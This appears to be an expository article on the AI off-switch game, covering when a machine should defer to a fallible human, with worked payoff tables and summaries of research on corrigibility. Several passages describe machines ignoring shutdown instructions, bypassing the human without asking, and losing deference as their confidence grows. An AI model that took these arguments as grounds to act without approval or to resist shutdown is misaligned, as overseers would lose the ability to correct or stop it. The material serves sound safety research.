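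The argument for deferring weakens once the human can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has quite good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

### The condition for deferring

Suppose that she approves the action by the logit rule, with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−λU)). Acting is worth E[U] on average and waiting is worth E[π(U)U], so the machine should wait if

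E[(1 − π(U))U] < 0 and E[π(U)U] > 0

Waiting is better than acting if the first inequality holds, and better than switching off if the second holds. Dividing the first by the probability that she rejects the action, and the second by the probability that she approves it, turns them into conditions on the action's average value given her response. The machine should wait if the action would be bad on average given a rejection and good on average given an approval.

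If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is

σ²λE[π(1 − π)] − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the machine's best guess)

The first term is what the machine gains because her decision depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If the machine is certain of U, σ is zero and the machine gains nothing by deferring to someone who errs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, checked this in 1,000 simulations where the machine learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons, and found that a machine that kept only its single best estimate never deferred.

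A designer could make the machine defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the machine produces, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### What it costs to misjudge the person

Suppose that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The person decides correctly with probability c = 1/(1 + exp(−λ)) in both cases. Acting yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting yields

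0.6c − 0.4(1 − c) = c − 0.4

so the machine should wait if c is above 0.6, which means that λ is above log 1.5, or about 0.41. If asking her cost 0.05, she would have to be right 65% of the time, and λ would have to exceed 0.62.

The machine has to use its own estimate, λ̂. The table shows what happens when it gets her precision wrong in each direction.

| True λ | λ̂ | What the machine does | Payoff | Best available payoff | Loss |
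|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | Acts alone | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 2 | Waits | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Underestimating her precision loses more than five times as much value here as overestimating it. In reward inference, overestimating precision did more harm, because the observer could become almost certain of the wrong reward. In the off-switch game, overestimating her precision only makes the machine hand over the decision. At worst she then chooses at random, so the action goes ahead half of the time and its expected value falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the machine underestimates the precision of a person who never errs, it gets 0.2 instead of 0.6.

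This ranking depends on how confident the machine is that the action is good. If it assigns probability p to the action being good, and the stakes are still +1 and −1, it should wait when c exceeds p.

| Probability that the action is good | λ above which waiting pays | Largest loss from underestimating λ | Largest loss from overestimating λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
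| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Above 75%, overestimating her can do more harm, since she can prevent few bad actions but may block many good ones.

Unequal stakes can change the answer again. If the action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, acting yields 0.49 on average. A logit chooser almost never approves an action worth −50 to her, so waiting for her decision is better than acting if λ is above about 0.06, even though at that precision she blocks almost half of the good actions. This result assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little support for that in their experiments. If she were right 55% of the time whatever the stakes, waiting would yield only 0.32 on average.

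### Who holds the switch

The machine does not need a value for λ if it knows how often people decide correctly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, replace the logit rule with two probabilities: that the person makes the right decision when the action is good, and that she does so when it is bad. Call these r₊ and r₋. In the worked case, waiting beats acting if

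0.4r₋ > 0.6(1 − r₊)

The left side is the average loss she prevents, and the right side is the average gain she blocks. Someone who approves everything does neither, so waiting for her has the same result as acting. Someone who stops every bad action and half of the good ones is still worth waiting for, because she prevents an average loss of 0.4 and blocks an average gain of only 0.3.

If the machine does not know who will answer, it should average these probabilities over the people who might. Averaging their precisions instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose the person comes from the earlier mixture, half with a precision of 0 and half with a precision of 5, and the machine is 80% sure the action is good. At the average precision of 2.5, people would be right 92% of the time, so the machine would wait. But people in this mixture are right only 75% of the time on average, so waiting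 yields 0.55, while acting would yield 0.60.

The average also has to be taken at the stakes of the decision the machine faces. A single λ fitted to this population's choices between options that differ by 0.2 would lead to the same mistake. If the machine could tell the two groups apart, it would wait only for the precise people and earn 0.70 on average.

### Obedience under a wrong model

In the off-switch game, the person answers once, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives a series of orders from a noisy person. It estimates her reward from the orders so far and does what is best under that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else. If its model of her is right and she sometimes errs, an ideal machine of this kind does better than one that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until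 it follows only the orders that are best for her.

Milli and colleagues then gave the machine a wrong λ̂. If the machine uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of her reward, its actions don't change, because a wrong λ̂ only rescales the estimate. If it also uses a prior, a wrong λ̂ can change its actions, because λ̂ determines how much weight her orders get against the prior. The machine in the worked case has a prior of 0.6, so λ̂ matters there.

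In simulations, leaving something the person cares about out of a machine's model did more damage than including something irrelevant. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes speed and fuel but not how much noise the robot makes. An order to take a slower, quieter route at night then looks like a mistake. Machines with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. Machines with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

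Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a machine's reward model is missing features. A maximum-likelihood machine that has seen only one order should nearly always agree with it, because the reward that best explains the order is one that makes it the best choice. So the machine obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If it often would not, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this improved the results of machines with missing features and did not harm the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

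Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a machine protected against one kind of modelling error can still ignore people when it has another. In one example, there is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong in the machine's reward function, and the machine does not know this. In half of the cases with this error, the machine takes an action that leaves the person 50 worse off because it calculates that the action is worth 54 to her. It then ignores her instruction to shut down. Averaged over all cases, this loss is 2.5, which is more than the most she could gain from the other cases, so she would be better off without the machine. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown instruction, she can gain 0.9 on average. This hard-coding fails to protect her if the machine can find a route that avoids the point where she could stop it.

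### When each side knows something the other does not

The person in the original game knows exactly what the action is worth to her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let both sides have private information. In their example, a machine has a program that will delete some files, and it can see whether the code is legacy or modern. Only the person knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

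| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the human should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The machine does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which yields 1.75. It should therefore sometimes bypass her even though she is perfectly rational.

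If the machine always asks, she decides correctly every time about modern code and wrongly every time about legacy code. No single positive λ describes her, because her errors come from what she cannot see. Estimating her precision from her past decisions would therefore give a result that depends on how often each type of code had come up.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without any loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the best machine defer to her less often. The person can also learn something from being asked. If the machine asks only about modern code, she can tell that any code it asks about is modern.

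### Whether deference should depend on rationality at all

In all of these models, the machine stops deferring if it considers the person too unreliable. Many researchers find this unacceptable for an off switch, whose purpose is to protect people when the machine is wrong.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows how little human error is needed to make asking not worthwhile. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel and thinks that its value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking a user who never errs yields 40.5. If the chance of a wrong answer is fixed, asking stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds about 1.2%. Under the logit rule, the user can err more often, because most errors occur when the hotel's value is close to 0. Asking is then worthwhile if λ is above 0.15, the value at which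 the user is wrong about 8% of the time, which is still a demanding standard for people who may be tired or in a hurry.

Neth accepts that ignoring a misleading answer is reasonable if the machine's prior is reasonable. But researchers proposed the off-switch approach because they did not know how to specify a correct reward function, and Neth argues that a correct prior is probably just as hard to specify. Even a perfect λ̂ does not help if the prior is wrong. Suppose the machine in the worked case is 90% sure that its action is good, although the true chance is 40%, and it correctly thinks λ is 2. It would wait only if it thought λ was above 2.2, so it acts and gets −0.20 on average, whereas waiting would have averaged 0.28.

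The machine also cannot learn λ just by watching people. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to separate what someone wants from how well she pursues it.

A related objection is that deference fades as the machine learns. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to let them overrule it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection against Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the off-switch game, as Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts. The second table above shows the effect, with the λ the machine requires rising from 0.41 to 4.60 as its confidence rises from 60% to 99%. Losing deference is dangerous if the machine has confidently learned the wrong values. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that even a machine with a correctly specified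 goal of human welfare would gain from making an override less likely, if it treats that goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defends the approach for the cases that matter most. People rarely demand that a useful machine shut down, so an urgent request is credible evidence that something terrible may happen. A machine that cares about the outcome should then want to stop, even if it was confident before. The example with a possible loss of 50 supports this, since a very noisy logit chooser's rejection was enough to change the decision. But the argument requires that the machine already give catastrophe some probability, and that people be better at recognising catastrophes than at judging small matters.

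Other researchers design machines that don't need to estimate the person's rationality. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the machine a separate reward for waiting and weights it so heavily that no gain on the task can outweigh it. The machine then waits however noisy the person is. In the worked case, this policy loses 0.05 per decision if λ is 0.2, and nothing if λ is above 0.41. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result also assumes the machine already tries to maximise a person's utility, and offers a construction that makes a machine with any goal accept shutdown.

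Fixed rules can have drawbacks too. Thorstad discusses agents trained to have no preference about how long they keep running. These agents do not resist shutdown, but they also pass up rewards they could get only by running longer.

Even under a fixed rule, human reliability determines whether deference does any good. Nayebi proves that a machine can defer every time and still do harm on average. A benefit is guaranteed only if the person always switches the machine off when continuing would be worse in expectation, and a logit chooser with a finite λ sometimes fails to. The toddler in the car raises the same problem. A designer can solve it by giving the switch to a parent, but must then judge who is reliable enough to hold it.
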